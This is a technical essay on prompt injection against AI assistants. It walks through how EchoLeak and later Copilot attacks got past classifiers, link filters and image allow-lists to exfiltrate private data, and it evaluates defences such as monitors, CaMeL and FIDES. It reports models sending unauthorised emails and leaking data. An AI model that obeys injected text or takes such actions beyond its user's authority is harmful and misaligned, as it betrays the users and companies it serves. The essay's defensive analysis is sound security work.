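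All five crossings were in software that Microsoft ran. Ravia knew of no setting that a customer's administrators could have used to prevent the attack. Administrators could have limited the possible loss by restricting what employees, and therefore Copilot, could open. A map is still useful to customers because it shows which assumptions to ask the vendor about.

### The injection classifier

Microsoft used a classifier, a program trained to recognise prompt injections, to keep them from reaching the model. Aim's email got past it because it was written as if to the employee and did not mention an AI, so it looked much like a legitimate email asking someone to do something. Ravia adds that injections can appear in any language, tone or subject, and that developers have few good collections of real ones for training a classifier.

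Ravia thinks detecting such an email is very difficult, though "not completely unattainable". OpenAI is more pessimistic about filters that sort incoming text into safe and malicious. It says they usually miss fully developed attacks, because spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. Its example is an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that was meant to make ChatGPT send an employee's name and address to an outsider. In tests with one particular user request, the email worked half the time.

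A better classifier might have caught Aim's email, but an attacker could have rewritten the email to get past it. Only a control that did not have to recognise the email would have stopped the attack either way, and in practice that means a control later in the path. The map should therefore mark a classifier as "reduces", not "blocks".

### Outside email beside internal files

Only employees could use Copilot, and it could open only the files that the employee using it was allowed to open. These rules were meant to keep private files from outsiders and from colleagues without permission. They worked as designed during the attack, because the employee was entitled to see everything Copilot retrieved, but they did not check whose instructions Copilot was following.

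Ravia calls the result an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data in its context window without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, Copilot acted as a confused deputy when an email from outside the company directed the model to information from inside it.

The term "scope violation" is narrower than "prompt injection". A stranger's email that makes an assistant write a bad summary is an injection, but it does not violate scope unless it makes the assistant draw on other data. Ravia argues that a narrower name helps engineers design a narrower defence. The precedent is the stack overflow, a kind of memory error for which engineers developed a specific protection after distinguishing it from related errors. Aim had a commercial reason to promote the idea, since it sold a product that it said could detect scope violations. The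 distinction is still useful for mapping because it directs attention to the point where outside text meets private data, whatever the text looks like.

Ravia's definition of a scope violation fits EchoLeak better than Goldman's. Copilot was authorised to read the data, but it lacked a rule about which sources could influence its use of that data. Goldman describes a scope violation as the model reaching data beyond what it is authorised to handle, which would wrongly suggest that stricter permissions were the answer.

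Reddy and Gujral propose that Copilot search internal sources by default and include outside messages only when the user asks for them. They write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses email from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. The drawback is that some useful answers need both kinds of source, such as one that compares a customer's complaint with the company's own records.

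The rule would also leave a gap, because an employee who asked about the stranger's email would still bring it into the context window, perhaps next to an earlier conversation containing private data. This may be why the same paper's table of defences against each step of the attack lists the rule as failing to stop the final leak. Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments, so the rule's effect and the table's entries are predictions.

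### Link removal

Copilot used a filter to remove links to outside websites from its replies, because a link's address can carry private data to the site when an employee clicks on it. The filter had to recognise every form of link that the chat window would display, but it missed some. The same gap let through images, which could send data without a click.

Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft's attempts to block the attack failed because AI is so unpredictable and can be attacked in so many ways. That explains the classifier's failure better than the link filter's. The filter missed some forms of link, a kind of mistake programmers also make in software that has nothing to do with AI. They can fix that mistake completely, but nobody knows how to completely fix a model's tendency to follow injected instructions.

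Checking destinations at the point of display would have stopped the leak. The window has to work out where each link or image leads before showing it, so software can check the destination then, however the model wrote the link or image. Reddy and Gujral also suggest allowing only a small set of formatting in replies and discarding the rest. Adding each newly discovered form to the filter would be less reliable, because the filter could still miss the next form that the window can display.

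### The restriction on where images load from

The browser would load images only from an allow-list of permitted destinations. Web developers call this kind of restriction a content security policy. When Copilot's reply contained an image on the researchers' own server, the browser refused to request it, which stopped the simplest version of the attack.

The researchers then looked for a permitted site that would make the request for them. The list had nearly thirty entries, several of which covered every address under a large Microsoft service. They found a route through SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but it required the employee to accept an invitation. They also found a service belonging to Teams, Microsoft's chat program, that needed no action from the employee. It fetched content from an outside address on request, and the private data travelled with the request.

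The browser correctly enforced the list of permitted sites, but Microsoft wrongly assumed that a permitted site would be the data's final destination. Who owned the site mattered little, because a company can own a service and still let strangers decide where it sends its requests.

For this control to work, Microsoft would have had to exclude from the list any site that fetches addresses for other people. Reddy and Gujral suggest a shorter list without entries that cover whole domains. They also suggest sending all images through an intermediary server that accepts only addresses the company's software has signed in advance. A new address generated by the model would have no signature, so the server would reject it.

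### Mapping mistakes that came back

These mistakes recurred in Copilot a year later. In June 2026, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described an attack that began when an employee clicked a link to Microsoft's own search page. Copilot treated the search text in the link as instructions. A list of entry points that included only emails and documents would have missed this one.

Microsoft had a control meant to stop Copilot's replies from loading images, but it took effect only when the reply was complete. The window displayed the reply while the model was still writing it, so the browser had already requested the image by then. Someone who mapped automatic image loading and the control against it could still have missed this gap if the map didn't show when each control acts. Varonis recommends cleaning the output as the window displays it.

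The data then left through Microsoft's Bing, which was on the allow-list and fetched an outside address on request. Bing was already on the list Ravia published in 2025. Microsoft says it looks for variants of every flaw reported to it. It fixed SearchLeak and found no evidence of misuse. Varonis advises companies to review every permitted site that fetches addresses supplied by users.

In December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reported three more zero-click attacks on Copilot, found by the EchoLeak research team, which is now part of Cato Networks. One of them again used an image and passed the data through Bing (Nexo Causal, *ReLeak*, 2026). Microsoft had fixed all three by 15 November, and the researchers knew of no real attacks. A sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, also failed to block outgoing traffic, contrary to its documentation (AIAIAI.FYI, *Cato AI Labs details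 three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026). The map should therefore distinguish controls that have been tested from those that are only documented.

A long list of controls can also give false confidence. The Next Web notes that a link filter based on domain reputation would have let the SearchLeak link through, because it led to Microsoft. The browser's allow-list let the stolen data out through Bing for much the same reason. The two controls are at opposite ends of the path, but both assume that a Microsoft address is safe, so an attacker who can misuse Microsoft addresses gets past both.

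A less obvious pair in EchoLeak was the classifier and Copilot's list of sources. Copilot normally names the sources of its answers, which could have led a suspicious employee to the stranger's email. But the model wrote this list, and the email instructed it not to mention the message. If the injection got past the classifier and the model followed it, the source list would not expose it. A record kept by the retrieval software would have listed the email regardless of what the model wrote.

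## Filters, text marking and model training

The classifier that missed Aim's email in the EchoLeak case is one of a group of controls that act near the point where an outsider's text reaches the language model. In the five-step model of data theft, these controls work on step 2, by detecting the text, or on step 3, by making the language model less likely to follow it. They are attractive because a company can add them without changing what its assistant may read or do.

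Filters, text marking and model training are all probabilistic controls, so each stops only some share of attacks. A deterministic control enforces fixed rules outside the model, whatever the model outputs. Researchers judge a probabilistic control by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach a stated goal. This rate is usually much lower against a fixed set of old attacks than against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and changes the attack after each failure.

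### Classifiers

A classifier for prompt injection is usually a small language model trained on examples of ordinary text and known injections. It gives each incoming email or web page a score, and software withholds anything that scores above a threshold. Like Microsoft's classifier in EchoLeak, it relies on injections looking different from legitimate text.

Running a small model takes little compute, so the main drawback is false alarms. If Dana's company received 5,000 genuine emails a day and its classifier wrongly flagged 1% of them, the company's assistants would overlook 50 genuine messages a day. Raising the threshold would reduce that number but let more injections through. Employees may learn of a false alarm when a customer complains that nobody replied. A missed injection is harder to notice, because the classifier's log lists the email as safe.

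Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested two versions of Meta's classifier Prompt Guard on emails that contained a doubtful claim instead of an obvious command. They generated 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, which in one version claimed that the assistant already had authority to act. The researchers then measured AUROC, which is how often the classifier gave an email with the claim a higher score than one without it. The first version of Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.43 and the second 0.59, where guessing would give 0.5.

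This was a hard test for a tool that reads only the email, because whether the claim is true depends on what the user has allowed, and the tool can't determine that from the email.

### A second model as judge

A company can also ask a full-sized language model whether a text contains an injection. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) includes a version that answers only yes or no. The model can assess meaning as well as wording, and developers can give it the user's request for comparison. However, it has to read the attacker's text, so the method assumes that the text will not manipulate it as it might manipulate the assistant. If the model wrongly approves a text, the approval looks the same as a correct one. Each check also adds the cost and delay of another model call.

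*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes two other detectors, which observe how incoming text affects a model. Data Sentinel gives a detector model the text along with a small task that has a known answer. If the model fails the task, the text has probably diverted it. MELON runs the assistant a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the assistant makes the same tool call both times, the incoming text probably caused the call, rather than the user's request.

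Both methods rely on the attacker not knowing the wording of the hidden task or request. MELON also has to run the model twice, and it can raise a false alarm if a harmless request leads to the same tool call.

### Reading the model's internal activity

TaskTracker, a detector developed by researchers at Microsoft, uses the model's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. It records them after the model has read the user's request and again after the model has read the outside text, and a simple classifier examines the difference. The method assumes that taking on a new task changes the activations in a detectable way, however the attacker worded the instruction.

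The method needs access to the model's internals. A company that runs its own model can use it, but a customer who rents one over the internet usually depends on the vendor to apply it. Developers also have to train a separate classifier for each model. TaskTracker can fail if the injected request is very similar to the user's own. The stranger's question to Dana is a difficult case because she had asked her assistant to answer routine questions, and the stranger sent one.

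### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting marks text from outside sources, for example with special characters around or throughout it, and uses the system prompt to instruct the model to treat marked text only as data. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text to keep the model on task.

Both methods are easy to add and work with any model, since developers only have to change the prompt. They depend on the software correctly identifying untrusted text and on the model treating marked text as untrusted. When marking fails, the sign is a tool call that the user's request does not explain, which someone can see only by comparing the calls with the requests.

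### Training the model to rank instructions

OpenAI's instruction hierarchy is a training method that ranks the system prompt highest, then the user's request, then text returned from tools. The model trains on examples in which these levels conflict and learns to follow the higher one. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of research on agents, notes that most of the evidence for such training comes from models answering prompts, not from agents in real use.

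SecAlign trains a model on pairs of replies to the same input, one following the legitimate instruction and the other following the injected one, to make the first more likely. Meta has released Llama models trained this way. The approach depends on the model generalising from the injections in its training data to new ones. Only someone who controls the model's weights can apply it, so most companies get this protection by choosing a vendor that provides it.

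Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found two unwelcome effects when they compared a 70-billion-parameter SecAlign model with the Llama model it came from. They gave each model an email tool and a system prompt that allowed it to send mail when the user had authorised it or company policy supported it. The user asked only for a summary, so neither model should have sent any replies.

| Emails in the test | Llama sent a reply | SecAlign sent a reply |
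|---|---|---|
| No claim of authority | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Claim of authority | 54.0% | 88.2% |

The false claim made little difference. Both models often went beyond the request even without it, SecAlign more often. The researchers suggest that SecAlign's training taught it to resist recognisable injection patterns, or was based on a simpler setting in which outside text never justifies an action.

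In another test, both models were asked to summarise emails containing injections from a set of 4,300 written by people, and to report anything suspicious. Neither model sent any mail, but Llama reported 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%. When a model ignores an injection without reporting it, the user is protected that time, but the security team doesn't learn about the attack.

Safety training can also affect which data an agent gives away. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents During Task Execution* (Alizadeh et al., 2025) describes attacks on a fictitious banking agent that handled personal data. On average, about 20% of the attacks in the first 16 tasks made the agent leak the targeted data, and about 15% did in a larger set of 48. Most models withheld passwords even when they followed the injection, but disclosed other personal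 data. The researchers think safety training is the likely reason. Safety training would not help Dana's company much, because a planned discount does not look like a password or a similar secret.

### From fixed attacks to adaptive ones

Developers of these defences once reported attack success rates close to zero. Most had tested them on fixed collections of attacks, or with automatic methods not adapted to the defence. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which simulated agents encounter injections while doing office tasks, 2% of attacks succeeded against Meta's SecAlign model. When Nasr and colleagues ran the benchmark's own attacks against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, they found success rates as low as 1%.

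The researchers then attacked 12 published defences, two of them aimed at jailbreaking. Like an adaptive attacker, they chose the approach they thought most likely to work against each defence. Some of these approaches used programs that proposed an attack, observed the result and tried to improve on it. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants. They assumed that attackers knew the defence and had plenty of computing power, and they checked successful attacks by hand.

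The table gives the share of attempts in which the automated attacks got past a defence and made the model do what the attacker wanted.

| Defence | Type | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Text marking | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeated request | Over 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Model training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Over 90% each |
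| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Comparison of two runs | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the method |

Two results do not fit the table because the attacker's goals were different. Against StruQ, an earlier training method, the attacker had to make the model print a fixed phrase and succeeded in every case. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker had to switch the model from one text-sorting task to another. The model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

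Human participants between them succeeded in all of a selected group of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The participants found 265 attacks that worked against spotlighting and 178 that worked against prompt sandwiching. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem either, because many of the successful texts looked harmless out of context. A detector strict enough to catch them would have blocked much more legitimate text.

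Seven months earlier, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* had reported a similar result for eight defences on two types of agent. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time in every case. The original attacks had a lower success rate even with no defence in place, so they had been a weak test of the defences.

These studies gave attackers advantages that a stranger writing to Dana would lack. For example, when Nasr and colleagues tested detectors, they let the attacking program see the detector's score after every attempt. They justify this by the long-standing rule in security research that the attacker should be assumed to know the system. They also argue that a defence is not secure if someone can break it with a day of rented computing. These arguments are a good reason to distrust claims of near-complete protection,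 but a 96% success rate in such a test does not mean that 96% of malicious emails would succeed against a real company. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, which made up most of the injections Google found on the web.

### The makers' figures

Since then, model makers have put more work into resistance to injection, and some now publish results for repeated attempts. The figures below give the share of attacks that made the model follow the injected instruction. The Claude figures come from Anthropic's own documents, as reported by VentureBeat and by The Decoder in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. For the four Claude models tested at 15 attempts, the figures are those reported by The Decoder. The GPT-5.6 figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

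| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Benchmark by the security company Gray Swan | 1 | 4.7% |
| | | 10 | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| | Operating a computer, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| | | 200 | 78.6% |
| | Operating a computer, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's test of indirect injection | 15 | 5.5% |
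| Claude Fable 5 | Same | 15 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Same | 15 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Same | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests of indirect injection | Average over attempts | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Same | Average over attempts | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Same | Average over attempts | 2.94% |

An attacker's success rate depends on the number of attempts as much as on the model, and the rate for many attempts cannot be calculated from the rate for one. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance, an attacker would succeed 38% of the time within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred. The reported rates are 33.6% and 63%, which suggests that attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios and kept failing in others. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures come from different tests, so the table cannot show which company's models resist attacks better.

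A model's resistance also depends on the kind of work it is doing. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack while coding but was quite easy to attack when it operated a computer through the screen. Dana's company should therefore look for results from assistants that read mail and search files. OpenAI reports a similar contrast between types of attack. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct injections generated by GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack its own systems, but on 3.77% of indirect ones.

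Anthropic's tests of its browser agents show how much protection filters and other safeguards can add to a trained model. The adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic reports that 8.0% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded without added safeguards, 7.6% with the old ones and 1.4% with improved ones. For Sonnet 4.5, the improved safeguards reduced the rate from 13.8% to 1.9%. These are shares of all attacks, so the share of environments in which at least one attack succeeded could be higher. Still, most of the adaptive attacks failed with the improved safeguards in place, a better result than the 2025 studies would suggest.

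Opus 5 did better, with no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) called Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model yet on an outside benchmark of indirect injection. Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5.5, published later that month, reported that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. None of these figures covers the newer Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

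Makers also differ in how much they publish. In a comparison of models from spring 2026, VentureBeat listed Anthropic's results for four kinds of use, several of which were tested at more than one number of attempts. OpenAI had published one score for GPT-5.5, covering one kind of use, and VentureBeat listed no injection test from Google for Gemini 3. A buyer may therefore have to ask a vendor for the test conditions in order to interpret a low number.

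### Whether training can solve the problem

The makers have a reasonable case. On comparable tests, attack success rates have fallen from one model to the next, even when an adaptive attacker makes repeated attempts. The model does not need to resist every attack if the company has other controls, and an attacker who fails 98 times out of 100 has to send more messages and is more likely to be noticed.

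Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that the tests cover a shrinking part of the problem. Most defences try to separate instructions from data, but an assistant's work often depends on information from outsiders. Suppose Dana's assistant receives an email saying that her director has approved sending the price plan to a distributor. Sending the plan is right if the director did approve it and a leak if not, but the email's wording can be identical in both cases.

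They argue that no policy can handle both cases correctly when the assistant cannot tell them apart, because it must send the plan with the same probability in each. If that probability is 30%, 30% of the attacks succeed and the assistant wrongly blocks 70% of the genuine requests. Lowering it to 5% stops most attacks but blocks 95% of the genuine requests. Better training can change this probability, but it cannot supply the information the assistant needs to tell the cases apart.

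The argument depends on the assistant being unable to check the claim. But the assistant could check it by asking Dana, looking in a record of approvals or verifying the sender with a cryptographic signature. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that they have not shown that there will always be claims the assistant cannot check. They expect such claims to become more common as agents do more without supervision, which is plausible but still a forecast.

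They also tested how well models judge such claims. In 150 scenarios, the user had allowed an email assistant only to read, and an attacking model tried to make the assistant send a message. The attacker could revise its email up to 15 times in each of three runs. The attacker succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 0.67% for unoptimised emails. The best of the optimised emails also worked unchanged on other models, with success rates from 63.3% on GPT-5.4 to 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

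All of these models are older than Opus 5, so the rates may not hold for current ones. The attacks were also meant to trigger an unauthorised message, not to steal a particular piece of data. However, an Anthropic system card suggests that the problem may remain. It describes Mythos 5.1 as the most robust model on the injection benchmark, but also reports that the model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. A model can apparently get better at resisting injected commands without getting better at doubting false claims.

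Attackers can also plant false data that contains no instruction, which leaves no command for a filter to detect or for a trained model to ignore. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used this method to make browser agents, including Claude in Chrome, click where the attacker chose. They also used it to run an attacker's code through programming agents such as Codex and Gemini CLI. They attribute the flaw to agents mixing trusted and untrusted data.

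Some of the failures that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found are easier to reduce, because they came from unclear permissions and involved no attacker. In one test, a colleague's email contained two requests. The user had authorised the first but not the second, which was to write to an outside contact. GPT-5.2 wrote to the contact in 65% of the scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never wrote to the contact, but GPT-5.2 still did in 12% of cases. Dana's company should state such limits in its instructions to the assistant, since this takes almost no effort. If an outside message must never go out without approval, the software that sends the mail has to enforce the rule.

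## Limiting what the model can read and do

Even models that resist most injections follow some of them, so a company has to limit the damage an injected instruction can do. It can restrict which data the model can read and use ordinary software to control which tool calls run.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action that could harm the system or its surroundings. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on the current kind of language model can offer reliable safety guarantees. They recommend building agents for particular jobs, where developers can work out in advance which actions make sense.

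### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the permissions its job requires. Giving an assistant all of its user's permissions doesn't meet that standard. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a booking assistant that can see exactly what its user can see. This limit stops a dishonest user from reading coworkers' calendars, but it doesn't stop an injection in an event that somebody else created. It would be safer to let the assistant read only the times of events, which are all it needs to find a free hour. It would then never read the descriptions, where an outsider could put text.

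Permissions can also depend on the task. To answer routine questions, Dana's assistant needs the day's mail and the published product information. It does not need next season's price plan, so the software could withhold that folder until Dana asks for help with pricing.

Brodt and colleagues rate this kind of control as demanding to build, because developers must change how the agent gets its tools, and moderately demanding to maintain, because every new tool needs a rule. They class it as a way to limit damage. An attacker can still misuse whatever access the task requires.

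### Reference monitors

A reference monitor is a deterministic control that checks every action before it happens. The idea goes back to a 1972 study for the US Air Force. In an AI assistant, the model proposes a tool call, the monitor compares the call with a policy, and the tool runs only if the policy permits it.

How much a monitor stops depends on what it checks. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) built four increasingly strict monitors and tested each against 33 working variants of their attacks.

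| Monitor | What it checks | Variants admitted, out of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool allow-list | Whether the tool is on a permitted list | 27 |
| Simple argument checks | Also the details of the call, such as the recipient or file | 18 |
| Hardened argument checks | The same details, with protection against misleading ways of writing them | 6 |
| Task-bound permissions | Whether the user's task calls for this action, and whether it would send out confidential data | 1 |

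A tool allow-list would not have helped Dana, whose assistant needs both the file search and the email tool. A check on recipients might have failed too, since she asked the assistant to reply to people who write in. The rule about confidential data would have stopped the reply if the company had marked the price plan as confidential.

### The monitors with real models

Aljumaily and colleagues then ran the monitors with two real open-weight models, versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The models worked through 13 tasks using 12 simulated tools. Each combination of model and defence had 156 episodes with an attack and 78 without. A separate program judged whether any completed action went beyond what the user had authorised. Two of the researchers also labelled 200 attack episodes by hand, and each agreed with the program at least 96% of the time about whether the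 model had proposed the attacker's call.

| Defence | Attacker's goal reached, 1.5B model | Attacker's goal reached, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
| Tool allow-list | 42% | 67% |
| Simple argument checks | 10% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | 9% | 22% |
| Task-bound permissions | 1.3% | 7.7% |
| Text marking and a detector | 10% | 0% |
| Task-bound permissions, text marking and a detector | 0% | 0% |

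With the strictest monitor in place, the smaller model proposed the attacker's call in 64% of episodes and the larger one in 84%. The monitor blocked nearly all of these calls. It let the call through in 2 episodes with the smaller model and 12 with the larger one, all from one task in which the injection made the model put a false statement into a report it had permission to write.

Hardened checks did no better than simple ones here because the attacks did not vary how they wrote recipients, file names and similar details. The test with 33 variants separates the two monitors clearly because it varies these details. A company that tests a monitor only with standard attacks could therefore overestimate how well it works.

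The strictest monitor did little to reduce the models' usefulness. The larger model completed 99% of the attack-free episodes with or without it. The smaller model's completion rate rose from 50% to 71% with the monitor, because without one it took unauthorised actions of its own in 40% of those episodes.

These results probably overstate how well the strictest monitor would work in practice. Its permissions matched the judging program's rules, so it was bound to do well on the attacks those rules covered, as the researchers acknowledge. A real company would have to write its own rules and would leave gaps. The researchers also wrote the 13 tasks themselves, and both models are far weaker than current commercial ones.

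### Simulated attackers who keep trying

The same study includes simulations in which a formula replaces the model. One gave an attacker up to 25 attempts, on the assumption that prompt warnings, text marking and detectors weaken with each attempt. Every combination of these defences failed in all of the simulated campaigns, while the strictest monitor failed in 8%. When the simulated model always obeyed the attacker, this monitor let something unauthorised through in 23% of episodes, but never one of the most harmful actions.

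Results from the real models contradicted the assumption about weakening. From the measured success rates, Aljumaily and colleagues calculated that ten attempts against text marking combined with a detector would have a 38% chance of success on the smaller model and 0% on the larger one, compared with 100% in the simulation.

A second assumption in the formula, that the model would obey more often as attacks became stronger, also failed. In a separate test of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the obedience rate reached 50% at the third of six strength levels and dropped to 4% at the fourth. The levels turned out to be different kinds of attack and did not form a scale.

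This means that the simulated 100% is not evidence about real detectors. It is still no reason to rely on detectors, because none of the attacks on the real models adapted to the defence, and Nasr and colleagues broke similar detectors with attacks that adapted. The case for the monitor is stronger because the actions it can allow stay the same however often the attacker tries.

### Taint tracking

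Some rules depend on what the model has already read. With taint tracking, software records that a session or piece of data contains untrusted text and applies stricter rules from then on. A simple version marks the whole session. For example, after the assistant opens an email from outside the company, it can no longer send anything without approval.

Marking the whole session is safe but clumsy, because Dana's assistant would open a stranger's email within seconds and then need her approval for every reply. More precise systems keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions and label individual pieces of data instead of the whole session.

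### CaMeL, step by step

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by name, without receiving their contents.

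Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a gap in this design, which Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). For example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An injection in the notes cannot add a step to the plan, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address as Bob's. The correct plan then sends the document to the attacker.

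Their system, CaMeL, closes this gap by labelling data. For Dana's request, it would work as follows:

1. The privileged model sees only Dana's request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the mail, searches the shared files for each question, has the quarantined model draft an answer, and replies to the sender.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls. It stores the emails and files where the privileged model cannot see them.
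3. The quarantined model reads the stranger's email and the search results and writes a draft. The injection may persuade it to include the 18% discount.
4. The interpreter has labelled every piece of data with its source and with the people who may read it. The draft inherits the restrictions on everything that went into it, including the price plan.
5. Before the email goes out, a policy compares the labels with the recipient. The stranger is not among the people who may read the price plan, so the interpreter refuses to send the draft or asks Dana.

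Separating the models would not have been enough to stop the leak, because replying to the stranger was part of the legitimate plan. The labels would have stopped it, but only if somebody had restricted the price plan to the sales staff. Willison quotes the developers as saying that prompt injection is "not fully solved", partly because users have to write and update security policies. After two decades in application security, he is nervous about any design that asks ordinary users to do this.

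CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, against 84% for an undefended system, according to Aljumaily and colleagues. This seven-point drop is modest given that CaMeL provides a guarantee that does not depend on how the attacker words the text.

CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent may therefore carry out most of a long plan before failing at a forbidden last step. Checking one call at a time also cannot easily enforce a rule about the whole job, such as that the agent must resolve or escalate every incident ticket before finishing. Their extension checks the full plan before any tool runs. If the plan breaks a rule, the extension shows the model where, so that the model can repair the plan. The method simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

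### When several agents work together

Protecting each agent in a group separately does not protect the group. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. A user asked it to summarise job applicants' details and send the summary to a colleague. One agent read the details from a database that contained an injection, and a coordinating agent passed the summary to the third, which sent messages.

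The sending agent treated everything from the coordinator as its user's request, so it added the injected instruction to its plan and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The attack worked because each agent separated trusted requests from untrusted text internally but lost that separation when it passed text on. The researchers fixed this by giving agents a separate channel for data and having the interpreter reject any instruction to another agent if it contains the result of a tool call.

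The researchers tested the fix with five models and 949 attack cases for each. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the new channel. The attacks were a fixed set from a benchmark, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL, so the test provides little evidence about adaptive attackers. The researchers also switched off CaMeL's policies on where data may go, so the figures measure only whether an injection could change the plan.

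CaMeL's tracking is also incomplete. When untrusted data decides which branch of a program runs, the interpreter can leave a value marked as trusted even though the value depends on that data. The multi-agent version of CaMeL has the same problem.

### FIDES and the cost of labels

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), uses similar labels but plans more flexibly. It gives each piece of data an integrity label, which records whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it. Anything made from two pieces of data is only as trusted as the less trusted piece, and only people allowed to read both pieces may read the result. For example, if the stranger and Dana may read the stranger's email, and Dana and her director may read the price plan, then only Dana may read a draft based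 on both.

FIDES checks two main rules before a tool call. A consequential action may go ahead only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to take it. Data may go only to people who have permission to read it.

Unlike CaMeL, which fixes its plan before it reads anything, FIDES chooses each step as it goes. It hides a tool's result from the planning model only if that result would taint the session. The planning model can open hidden text when it has to, but doing so taints the session. It can also send a quarantined model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email requests a meeting. An attacker might make the answer wrong, but a yes or no can't contain an instruction.

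On AgentDojo, without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. However, the researchers had put an untrusted label on every field that the benchmark's attacks use, whereas a company would have to label its data without knowing where an attack will come from. The labels also control only the direct movement of data, so an attacker who can see which tools the agent calls may still infer information from the order of the calls.

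The checks alone were therefore enough to stop these attacks. FIDES lets the agent do more work with the checks in place. The table gives the share of tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when there was no attack.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
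| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES did worse on travel because GPT-4o often handled the hidden data badly. Hiding data also brought no benefit there, since the policy allowed most travel tools even in a tainted session. With o1, a stronger OpenAI model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

### Simpler designs

Many assistants do not need a system as elaborate as CaMeL or FIDES. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs, and CaMeL is an example of the one they call code-then-execute.

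| Design | How it works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it arrives in a result |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside text | Change the content of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer | Falsify the answer about that document |
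| Dual LLM | The planning model refers to untrusted text only by name | Change what the quarantined model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a program for software to run | Change the data that the program passes on |
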